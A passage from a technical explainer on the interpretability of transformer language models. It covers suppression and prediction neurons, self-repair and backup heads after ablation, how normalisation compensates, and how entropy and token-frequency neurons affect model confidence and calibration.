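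Neuron 31.9634 can also do the reverse, so no single label describes it. After "once", where "again" is plausible, the gate is slightly negative and the other input is positive, as in the last row of the earlier table, so the neuron raises "again" a little.

With this rule, Gerstner and Schütze counted 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons among the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B. Together these make up about 0.5% of the neurons, a much lower density than in Phi, but the cutoffs make the figures hard to compare. They required an excess kurtosis of about 231, and the neuron that lowers 300 of 50,000 tokens equally reaches only 162, so it would not qualify even without random effects. This may explain why their examples mostly concern one word and its variants rather than a class like years. As in GPT-2, most of these neurons are in the final layers.

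### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze also propose six classes that depend on how a gated neuron's output vector relates to its two input vectors. They treat a cosine similarity as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Because reversing the signs of w_in and w_out together leaves the neuron's output unchanged, only the size of the similarity between w_gate and w_out matters.

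| | w_out similar or opposite to w_gate | w_out unrelated to w_gate |
|---|---|---|
| w_out similar to w_in | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| w_out opposite to w_in | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| w_out unrelated to w_in | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction already in the residual stream. For example, neuron 28.4737 raises "review" where the model already predicts it. A depletion neuron weakens the direction it responds to. In the conditional version of either class, the gate responds to something else, such as whether a verb is likely to come next. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction by an amount that depends on the other input, and an orthogonal output neuron writes something unrelated to either input. The six case-study neurons represent these classes in the order enrichment, conditional enrichment,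 depletion, conditional depletion, proportional change and orthogonal output.

A depletion neuron that removes a predicted token resembles a copy suppression head, except that the token need not have appeared in the text. But depletion can also promote a token. The conditional depletion neuron 29.10900 raises "these" when the residual stream points away from "these" and towards words like "nowadays", where "these days" would also fit. It does this by depleting the "not *these*" direction. About 60% of the prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B have outputs orthogonal to their inputs, so we can learn little about when they lower their tokens by comparing the two.

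Across the 12 models, neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen what they respond to, and those in the last layers tend to weaken it (depletion). In GPT-2, however, the neurons with opposite input and output vectors are mostly in the early layers. The shift to suppression neurons at the end of GPT-2 is therefore a separate pattern from the shift to depletion at the end of newer models, although both could help remove predictions that are no longer useful.

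Looped models run the same block of layers several times, so a neuron in a late layer may run more than once. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that prediction and suppression neurons tend to be distributed in these models much as they are in ordinary ones. In most looped models, these neurons are mainly in the closing layers, which run only once, after the loop. Ouro has no closing layers, so its prediction and suppression neurons run on every pass. On later passes, its early layers move the residual stream away from the token predictions that the previous pass produced. A suppression neuron at the end of Ouro's block therefore directly affects the output only on the last pass.

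### What the weights leave out

Even in GPT-2, the weights show which tokens a neuron would lower but not when it fires or how strongly. Finding that out requires running the model on text, which takes far longer. Gerstner and Schütze needed less than a minute per model to compare the weight vectors, but about 25 hours on one graphics card to find the strongest activations of every neuron in OLMo-7B. It therefore makes sense to choose a few neurons by their weights and record activations only for those.

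The test also misses entropy neurons, the few neurons that act mainly through σ, because their values of d(t) are all close to zero. In every layer except the last, a neuron can also act through later components. For example, neuron 30.9996 in OLMo-7B lowers unusual tokens when they are present in the residual stream. It can also push 15 heads in the next layer to attend to the start of the text, which largely switches them off, but its list of lowered tokens doesn't show this effect.

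To test a possible suppression neuron in a circuit, one can first check whether the tokens at the bottom of its list form a class, then record its signed activation on ordinary text and multiply it by d(t)/σ for those tokens. If the neuron suppresses the class, the product should be negative in most cases where the activation is large. For a gated neuron, positive and negative activations need separate averages because their opposite effects could otherwise cancel.

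## Ablating a component when later ones compensate

Suppose an early head adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressor in a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the early head removes its 1 and also the suppressor's −0.7, because the suppressor no longer has a prediction of "Mary" to respond to. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3, so ablation alone understates how much the early head writes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the general version, in which an early component adds x, a later one adds −0.7x, and ablating the early one changes the logit by 0.3x.

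Researchers call it self-repair when later components change their output in a way that offsets an ablation. In this example, the output changes because a cancellation has stopped. No other head predicts "Mary" more than before, so no other part of the model has taken over the lost function, although the term "self-repair" suggests that one has. Rushing and Nanda call the cancellation "erasure" and its loss after an ablation "anti-erasure".

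Self-repair can also come from a backup head, which copies "Mary" more strongly once the early head is ablated. The table uses invented numbers to show how the logit of "Mary" changes with three different later components.

| Later component | Adds before ablation | Adds after | Combined effect before | Combined effect after | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor that responds to the early head | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
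| Suppressor that always subtracts 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 1 |
| Backup head | 0 | +0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The responsive suppressor and the backup head produce the same fall, so the total effect of the ablation is not enough to tell them apart. The suppressor that always subtracts 0.7 produces no self-repair. Erasure in this sense requires the early component to causally affect the later one.

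To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda subtract the change in the ablated head's direct effect from the change in the logit:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

In the first row this is −0.3 − (−1), or 0.7.

### The Hydra effect and MLP erasure

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's effect on the model's top-ranked token. On most prompts and in most layers, the layer's direct effect, through what it writes to the logits, was larger than the total effect of ablating it. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

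*The Hydra Effect* resample-ablated one attention layer at a time and compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the top token's logit much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many late MLP layers had been lowering the same token's logit, which is called MLP erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

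A simplified model shows how erasure and backup differ. It has an input u, an early component x = u, a later component f and an output y = x + f. In pure erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. In pure backup, f = 0 when x is intact and f = u when x is ablated, so y is always u. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but under erasure x never influenced the output.

For the aggregate results, McGrath and colleagues ablated every layer on 1,209 prompts. They defined the compensatory effect as the total change in direct effect across all later attention and MLP layers:

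compensatory effect = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They then fitted a line relating this to the ablated layer's own direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Compensation was incomplete at every layer past 13. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

When early layers were ablated, most of the response came from later attention layers. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had been erasing the token. The paper attributes the 92% to the Hydra effect, but by its own breakdown, the most regular compensation in the model happens mainly because these MLP layers stop erasing the token.

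The study measured whole layers rather than individual heads, which also leaves it unclear why the direct effect of attention layer 20 grew. A layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' direct effects, so it rises if a head starts promoting the token or stops suppressing it.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 Small has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still repairs itself, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may encourage it in GPT-2.

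### Where the 39% comes from

In GPT-2 Small, one can follow the compensation head by head. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers on the IOI task and recorded how much each later head contributed to the logit difference before the ablation (x_c) and after it (y_c). Head c's share of the self-repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i), summing over all later components i

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%.

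The sum in the denominator is a net change, so components that make the ablation worse reduce it and increase everyone else's share. With invented numbers:

| Head | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head A | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Negative head B | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Backup head | 0.1 | 2.1 | +2.0 |
| Another late head | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The changes add up to 3.2, and the two negative heads account for half of that. If the last head had not changed, their share would be 44%, although they would have done the same thing. The share also doesn't show how much of the damage the model repaired. The 39% is only the two negative heads' share of whatever net compensation there was, on one task and with one set of ablated heads.

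McDougall and colleagues argue that nearly all of the 39% is copy suppression, because the negative heads' attention depends on the name movers' output. They ran the IOI sentences normally, except that the negative heads received the name movers' output from sentences with unrelated names. The attention to "Mary" minus the attention to the first "John" then averaged just 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. Without a signal from the name movers, the negative heads attend to the two names almost equally, so they lower both logits by similar amounts and contribute little to the difference.

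This is good evidence that the name movers cause the negative heads to pick out "Mary". It is weaker evidence that the prediction of "Mary" alone causes this, because part of the name movers' influence comes from the component of their output perpendicular to the name's unembedding direction. So the 39% is copy suppression in the sense that the negative heads depend on the heads that copy the name, but the simplest account of how they detect the copying does not explain all of it.

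### Backup heads

Much of the remaining self-repair comes from backup heads. Both they and the negative heads raise the logit difference when the name movers disappear, but for opposite reasons:

| Head | What the name movers' output does to its attention to "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Increases it | Lowers the logit |
| Backup head | Decreases it | Raises the logit |

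McDougall and colleagues based the middle column on the model's weights. For each of 141 single-token names, they computed what a name mover would write after attending to it, then ranked all the names by how strongly a later head would attend to them as a result. The copied name tended to rank high for negative heads and low for backup heads. So while the name movers are working, their output keeps the backup heads from attending to "Mary".

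What backup heads respond to is unknown, but the evidence suggests that they don't simply react to the prediction of "Mary" in the opposite way to negative heads. Removing the part of the signal along the unembedding direction of "Mary" made little difference to how most backup heads responded. Adding only that part of L9H9's output to their input did not consistently make them attend less to the name either.

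Later measurements confirm that the backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also fixed the outputs of those eight heads to their values in the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This drop was only about half the 1.11 increase in the backup heads' direct effect, presumably because other components adjusted in turn.

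Gong and colleagues also propose a way to find unidentified backup heads. They measure the size of each head's ablation effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much it grows. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the growth is a response to losing the name movers in particular.

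However, a search for components whose ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed will probably miss suppressors. Ablating L10H7 changes the logit of "Mary" a lot while the name movers are predicting "Mary", but much less once they are removed, so L10H7 ranks near the bottom. One could find suppressors with this method by looking for the largest decreases in ablation effect.

### Do backup heads switch on?

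Rushing and Nanda doubt that the IOI "backup" heads act only when another component fails, because they saw the same heads copying names in ordinary text. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names as well. They speculate that many heads can do the same job, and that the first head to do it also signals that the job is done. They also note evidence against this, such as that induction heads do not seem to have such replacements.

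Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reject the idea of a switch altogether. They vary the strength λ of an early component's signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the information about which answer is right, and −1 substitutes its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. They propose that a later component's contribution to the correct answer follows a straight line:

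E(λ) = own + γλ

They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion is not representative, because they chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. They conclude that apparent backup is the release of opposition that was already present.

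The straight line is evidence against a switch, which would show no response until the signal dropped below some level. But a negative slope does not show that a head opposed the answer in the intact model. Compare two invented heads with γ = −1:

| Head | own | Contribution at λ = 1 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both are counterweights by this definition. They differ only in the intercept, which is why one stops lowering "Mary" while the other starts raising it. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured already had a positive combined direct effect before the ablation, so their response as a group isn't well described as a release of opposition, even if each head responds gradually.

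### How L11H10 compensates for L10H7

Later components can also compensate for the loss of a suppressor. L11H10 reads the residual stream after L10H7 has written to it, so it suppresses "love" less if L10H7 has already weakened that prediction. Without L10H7, the prediction stays strong and L11H10 suppresses it more.

Up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss runs through L11H10. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect by ablating L10H7's output only where later components read it. L11H10 should then have suppressed tokens that L10H7 had already suppressed, which would explain the result. The KL divergence changed little, which surprised them, so the evidence for this explanation comes from the loss alone.

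The IOI circuit scores that Wang and colleagues reported suggest how strong the compensation can be.

| Head removed | Rise in score when the other negative head is present | Rise when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| L11H10 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

L11H10 offsets about four fifths of the effect of removing L10H7. L10H7 cannot compensate for the removal of L11H10, because it is in an earlier layer. Removing L11H10 alone still has little effect, because L10H7 has already done most of the suppressing. These results come from a circuit in which everything else is mean-ablated, so the proportions may differ in the full model.

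### Self-repair on ordinary text

Most of the evidence so far comes from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on general text by resample-ablating individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using up to a million tokens per model. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it did not fully restore what the ablation removed.

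The compensation also varied greatly from token to token. Ablating the same head sometimes lowered the correct token's logit by nearly the head's full direct effect, and sometimes raised it because the compensation was larger than the loss. In Pythia-410M, head L20H14 often had a substantial direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. A rule such as "later layers restore 70%" may hold on average for factual prompts and whole layers, but it cannot correct an ablation score for an individual head on an individual text.

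### Compensation through normalisation

Some self-repair occurs even when no later head or neuron responds. If an ablation makes the residual stream smaller, the final normalisation divides it by a smaller scale, σ′ instead of σ, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. For a head with no later components to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

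Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 15. If removing the head makes σ/σ′ equal to 1.02, the remaining 14.5 is rescaled to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. At a ratio of 1.04, the logit rises by 0.08, even though the head's contribution was positive.

How often the scale shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Choosing tokens where the head has a large direct effect probably exaggerates the shrinkage, because the head's output then tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream.

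Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. To stop extreme values from dominating, they limited the fraction for each token to between 0% and 100% before averaging. This can make the average too high. If normalisation restored 60% of the effect on half the tokens and removed a further 60% on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the limited average would be 30%. They describe the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the same figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

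Other studies found smaller contributions from normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it. Their figure is lower partly because they replaced a signal with its value on a matching prompt, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, and partly because they measured the logit difference between two sets of answer tokens. Scaling logits up by 2% adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3, so studies that use a difference will usually find less of this effect.

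### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda then looked for the neurons responsible for MLP erasure. They ablated L10H11, a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and took the 2% of tokens where that layer compensated most. For each token, they selected the neuron that compensated most. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole was raising the correct token's logit.

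The largest change among 3,072 neurons is bound to be large, so we learn little from its size alone. We learn more from the neuron's original effect being negative, because if the neurons' changes were unrelated to their original effects, the top neuron's original effect would be positive about as often as other neurons' are.

A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. On more than 40% of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But different neurons did this on different texts. In Pythia-160M, no last-layer neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection with suppression neurons, but they did not test whether the two groups overlap. A connection would explain why the compensating neurons vary, since each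 suppression neuron suppresses only its own class of tokens.

Besides these few neurons, roughly 40% of the layer's neurons changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the top neurons' changes can add up to more than the layer's total self-repair.

### Measuring compensation around a suppressor

The following procedure separates these sources of compensation. It uses the accounting from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), a study of heads similar to the name movers on the IOI task.

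1. Record the direct effect of every head and MLP layer on the logit difference in the intact model, along with σ.
2. Ablate the early component, let everything after it respond, and record the logit difference and all the direct effects again. Use the original σ for both sets of direct effects.
3. Sort the changes into groups:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the logit difference, and D is the direct contribution that the ablation removed. R is the change in the suppressors' contribution, B is the change in all other components' contribution, and N is the remainder, which comes from normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, later components and normalisation restored 0.97 logits. The suppressors accounted for 0.32 of this, the other components for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

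This accounting also gives a rough limit, before any ablation, on how much the suppressors can restore. Those in GPT-2 XL subtracted 0.41 in the intact model, so they could restore about 0.41 at most unless they began to promote the answer. But the groups show only where the logit changes appeared, not what caused them. A late head may change because the early component is gone or because a head in between has changed. B is also a net figure, so large changes in opposite directions can cancel out. It helps to keep the individual changes and to look at single prompts as well as averages.

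4. Repeat the ablation with the normalisation scales fixed at their original values. Any compensation that remains must come from heads and neurons. When Gong and colleagues did this, the known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so normalisation was not the main cause. The fixed scale no longer matches the altered stream, however, so this run does not show what the ablated model would actually predict.

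5. Ablate the early component again while holding the suppressors at their original outputs. Then ablate the suppressors alone, and finally ablate them together with the early component. The next table returns to the opening example and shows the combined effect on "Mary" in each run.

| Intervention | Later component is a suppressor | Later component is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1 |
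| Ablate the early head | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ablate the early head, hold the later component | −0.7 | 0 |
| Ablate the later component only | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |

Holding the later component fixed lowers the logit by an extra 0.7 in both columns, so it shows how much compensation passes through that component but not whether the component is a suppressor or a backup. Ablating the later component alone distinguishes the two, because the logit rises for a suppressor and doesn't change for a backup. Joint ablation needs the right baseline. In the suppressor column, ablating both components lowers the logit by only 0.3 compared with the intact model, the same as ablating the early head alone. Compared with the model with only the suppressor ablated, it lowers the logit by 1, the early head's full contribution.

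Holding a suppressor fixed also creates a state that the model would never reach by itself, because the suppressor keeps lowering a prediction that has disappeared. Gupta and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models of several sizes. The last three columns show how much the logit difference fell.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Everything free to respond | Backups held | Backups and suppressors held |
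|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Pythia-410M fully compensates for the ablation. Most of this compensation depends on the suppressors, because holding them fixed as well as the backups adds 0.65 to the damage. Doing the same in Pythia-12B adds only 0.14. In Pythia-2.8B, the damage reaches twice the contribution that the ablation removed, so holding these heads fixed must do more than prevent compensation. The extra damage therefore can't be treated as a percentage of the compensation.

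6. Repeat the main comparison with a different replacement value, and with the early component only partly replaced. Ahmad and colleagues show why one value is not enough. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so the midpoint, 4, carries no information about which is which. Mean ablation sets it to about 4. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is further towards "false" than the false statement itself. This reverses the signal on the true statement (λ = −2) and doubles it on the false one (λ = 2). A suppressor that responds in proportion will therefore weaken and change sign on one prompt and grow stronger on the other. If a few intermediate values give a straight line, the component responds gradually, and its contribution at the original value shows whether it was suppressing the answer before anyone intervened.

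## Measuring the effect on confidence and calibration

Whether lowering the logit of "love" helps on average depends on q, the true frequency of "love" in contexts like "All's fair in love and". Suppose a component subtracts δ from the logit, which reduces the softmax sum from Z to Z′. A token's loss is ln Z minus its logit, so

change in expected loss = q · δ − ln(Z / Z′)

The expected loss therefore falls when q < ln(Z / Z′) / δ.

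Suppose the logits are 3 for "love", 2 for "war" and 2 for all other tokens together, and suppression lowers the logit for "love" by δ = 2. Z falls from 34.9 to 17.5. The probability of "love" drops from 58% to 16%, and that of "war" rises from 21% to 42%. The loss rises by 1.31 if "love" comes next and falls by 0.69 if it doesn't, so suppression lowers the average loss when "love" comes next less than 0.69/2, or about 34%, of the time.

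This break-even point is the average probability of "love" as its logit falls from 3 to 1. The first small reduction lowers the expected loss if the true frequency is below 58%, but the last one does so only if it is below 16%. If the true frequency is 25%, the best reduction is 1.41, which lowers the expected loss by 0.22, compared with 0.19 for the full reduction of 2.

A suppressor can therefore be useful even when it overcorrects. In this example, if the true frequency of "love" is 30%, the model goes from overestimating its probability by 28 percentage points to underestimating it by 14, but the expected loss still falls by 0.09.

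### Confidence and calibration

The usual measure of a model's confidence is the entropy of its output distribution:

H = −Σ p(t) · ln p(t), summing over all tokens t

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. It doesn't depend on which token actually came next, so it measures how confident the model is but not whether that confidence is justified.

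Suppressing a token can raise or lower entropy. It tends to flatten the distribution when the token is the leading one and to sharpen it when the token is a competing one. In the example, lowering the logit of "love" raises the entropy from 0.98 to 1.02, treating all other tokens as one. But if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, lowering one logit by 2 changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.37.

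Measuring calibration requires the actual next tokens. To draw a calibration curve, researchers group predictions by the probability the model gave them, then plot each group's average probability against how often the predicted tokens occurred. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 predictions a probability of 80%, about 800 of them should be right. A perfectly calibrated model's curve is a diagonal line.

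A well-calibrated model can still predict badly. A model that ignored the text and always gave each token its overall frequency in the language would be calibrated, because tokens given a probability of 5% would occur 5% of the time, but the model's loss would be very high. Errors can also cancel out in a calibration curve, for example when a model overestimates repeated tokens and underestimates new ones in the same probability group.

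### The overconfidence metric

McDougall and colleagues reduce the calibration curve to a single number. They subtract the diagonal from the model's curve and compare the remainder with the corresponding remainder for a perfectly overconfident model, which only makes predictions of absolute certainty. The comparison is a normalised inner product, meaning that one multiplies the two remainders at each point and adds up the results. A formula that fits their description is

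overconfidence = ∫ c · o / ∫ o²

where c is the model's remainder and o is that of the perfectly overconfident model. The perfectly overconfident model scores 1, and a perfectly calibrated one scores 0. A model whose errors have the same shape as o but a quarter of the size scores 0.25, and the score is negative if the errors mostly go the other way. A score of 0 does not prove good calibration, because errors at some probabilities can cancel errors at others.

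To find a head's effect, they remove its direct contribution to the logits, recalculate the metric and reverse the sign of the change. They measure the effect on entropy in a similar way, by comparing the final logits with and without the head's output. In both measurements, later components cannot respond to the removal, so L11H10 cannot compensate for the loss of L10H7.

Most attention heads in GPT-2 Small lower the entropy of the output. L10H7 raises it and has the most prominent effect of any head. L11H10 and L8H10, which McDougall and colleagues also class as negative heads, have noticeable effects too. All three stand out on the overconfidence metric. According to the figure caption, L10H7 decreases overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. The paper shows these results as heat maps and gives no numerical values for individual heads.

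### Two statements that conflict

The text of the 2023 preprint by McDougall and colleagues contradicts that caption. It states that removing L10H7's direct effect is enough to change the model from net overconfident to net underconfident. If so, L10H7 adds confidence, but the caption describes it as reducing overconfidence. The version published in 2024 contains both statements unchanged.

The caption is more likely to be right. L10H7 raises entropy, as expected of a head that suppresses tokens the model strongly predicts, and according to the paper's abstract it improves calibration. The sentence in the text may have "overconfident" and "underconfident" swapped, in which case the intact model is slightly underconfident and becomes overconfident without the head.

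That correction would create another problem, though. McDougall and colleagues divide each head's effect by the model's original overconfidence, so if that value were negative, every effect in the heat map would have its sign reversed. Someone would have to recalculate the metric to settle the question, which is feasible on a model as small as GPT-2 Small.

Even if the caption is right, we need the actual values to know whether L10H7 improves calibration. Suppose the model scores 0.05 without the head. A score of 0.02 with the head would be closer to zero, but a score of −0.08 would be further away, even though the head had reduced overconfidence.

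### Neurons that flatten the whole distribution

A component can also make the model less confident without targeting any particular token, by increasing σ, the scale in the final normalisation. This shrinks the differences between all the logits. The next table compares the two approaches on the earlier example, with all other tokens again counted as one.

| | "love" | "war" | All other tokens | Entropy |
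|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.98 |
| Logit of "love" lowered by 2 | 16% | 42% | 42% | 1.02 |
| σ doubled | 45% | 27% | 27% | 1.07 |

Doubling σ flattens the distribution but leaves "love" in first place, while suppression moves it to last. Flattening reduces the expected loss if the true frequency of "love" is below 51%, and suppression does so if it is below 34%. At 45%, flattening lowers the expected loss slightly and suppression raises it. At 20%, suppression lowers it by 0.29 and flattening by only 0.16.

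Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 23.945, in the last layer of one of their GPT-2 Medium models, appears to work through σ. Its weights were the 15th largest of any neuron in the model, but its effects on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. This was surprising because training penalised large weights, and a neuron in the last layer can affect only the output.

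"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" fixed one neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the final LayerNorm's scale (σ) and the entropy of the next-token distribution, while leaving the rank of the true next token mostly unchanged. The paper calls this an entropy neuron. Neuron 22.2882 writes in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.886), and increasing its activation reduced σ and the average entropy. One of the paper's GPT-2 Small models has a similar pair with even stronger effects.

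The second neuron can reduce σ because the residual stream may already have a component in that direction. Suppose the stream has a length of 3 along a direction that doesn't affect the logits and a length of 4 perpendicular to it, for a total length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Adding 3 along the first direction raises the total to 7.2, which increases σ by 44%. Subtracting 3 lowers the total to 4, which reduces σ by 20%.

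Gurnee and colleagues were puzzled to find that increasing the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy. This may have happened because the residual stream already pointed in the opposite direction to the neuron's output, so the output first cancelled what was there. They concluded that the mechanism may be more complicated than a general signal of uncertainty. They also warned that fixing the activation by hand doesn't show that the model uses the neuron to regulate its confidence.

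### Testing the effect of normalisation

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, examined how entropy neurons can write so much while barely affecting the logits. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small converts 768 dimensions into about 50,000 logits, but about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions.

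To measure how much of a neuron's influence depends on σ, they mean-ablated it twice, once allowing σ to change and once holding it at its original value. They recorded the average absolute change in loss each time and calculated

share due to normalisation = 1 − (change with σ held) / (change with σ free)

On 25,600 tokens of web text from the public C4 dataset, holding σ fixed made a large difference for six selected entropy neurons but no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

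| Models | Approximate share of entropy neurons' effect due to normalisation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 | 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B, Gemma 2B | 30–40% |

The second group's entropy neurons must affect the output in other ways too. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout makes entropy neurons more common. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. In the version with dropout, the unembedding matrix's least influential directions had a weaker effect on the logits, which makes it easier for entropy neurons to act through σ alone.

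This experiment measured the absolute change in loss, so helpful and harmful effects count equally. It shows that entropy neurons act through normalisation, but not that they improve the model's predictions.

### An entropy neuron on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues studied how neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, acts in normal use. They reset its activation to its mean only when it rose above the mean, which they call clipping. Clipping removes only activity that the text produced, unlike fixing the activation at arbitrary values.

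The neuron's activity raised the loss slightly when the model predicted the right token, but lowered it much more when the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", to make "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently, and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

Repeated text makes models very confident because induction heads can copy the continuation from earlier. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and, during the repeat, clipped one entropy neuron's activation to its average over the first occurrence. This reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model much less certain. Clipping other entropy neurons, such as 11.584 and 11.2123, raised the entropy slightly, so these neurons don't all push confidence in the same direction.

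The effect was weaker on naturally repetitive text. In 1,000 passages from C4 that contained a repeated six-token sequence, clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%.

The neuron seems to respond to repetition in general more than to any particular word. Its activation averaged about 9 during a repeat, but fell to about 4 when the researchers forced one induction head, L5H1, to attend only to the first token, which largely disables it. Replacing that head's output with its average during repeats left the activation at about 8, although this removes the information about which token to copy. L10H7, by contrast, depends on that information.

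In an exact repeat, copying is always right, so making the model less confident in the copied token can only increase the loss. Any benefit must come from texts where the repetition breaks off. For example, a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" may later use "Mr." to introduce someone else. Stolfo and colleagues give this example for another neuron, 11.2870, which fires mainly in the first few tokens of a repeat, when it is least clear that the repetition will continue.

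### Neurons that follow token frequency

When a model has little information about the next token, it can fall back on how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's output distribution tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies when its entropy was higher. They then looked for neurons that control this distance. They call a neuron a token frequency neuron if much of its effect comes from raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. If such a neuron adds 0.2 times the natural log of each token's frequency to its logit, the logit of a token 100 times as common as another rises by 0.92 relative to the other's.

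They identified these neurons with a test similar to the one for σ. After mean-ablating a neuron, they restored the part of the logits along the frequency direction and measured how much of the change in loss disappeared. Much of the change disappeared for some neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M, and about 60% disappeared for the strongest neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. (For GPT-2 Small, they estimated token frequencies from OpenWebText.) In GPT-2 Small, however, entropy neurons had a much larger effect on the distance from the token frequencies than these neurons did.

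Stolfo and colleagues' main example is neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M. On ordinary text, its activity moves the output closer to the token frequencies and raises the entropy, which increases the loss when the model's top prediction is right. The neuron does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, although one might expect the reverse. They conclude that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the token frequencies.

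On repeated text, neuron 23.417 has the reverse effect on entropy. Clipping it there raises entropy, so its normal activity makes the model more confident. Clipping also tends to increase the loss on tokens the model predicted well and reduce it on tokens it predicted badly, which is the opposite of the pattern for neuron 11.2378.

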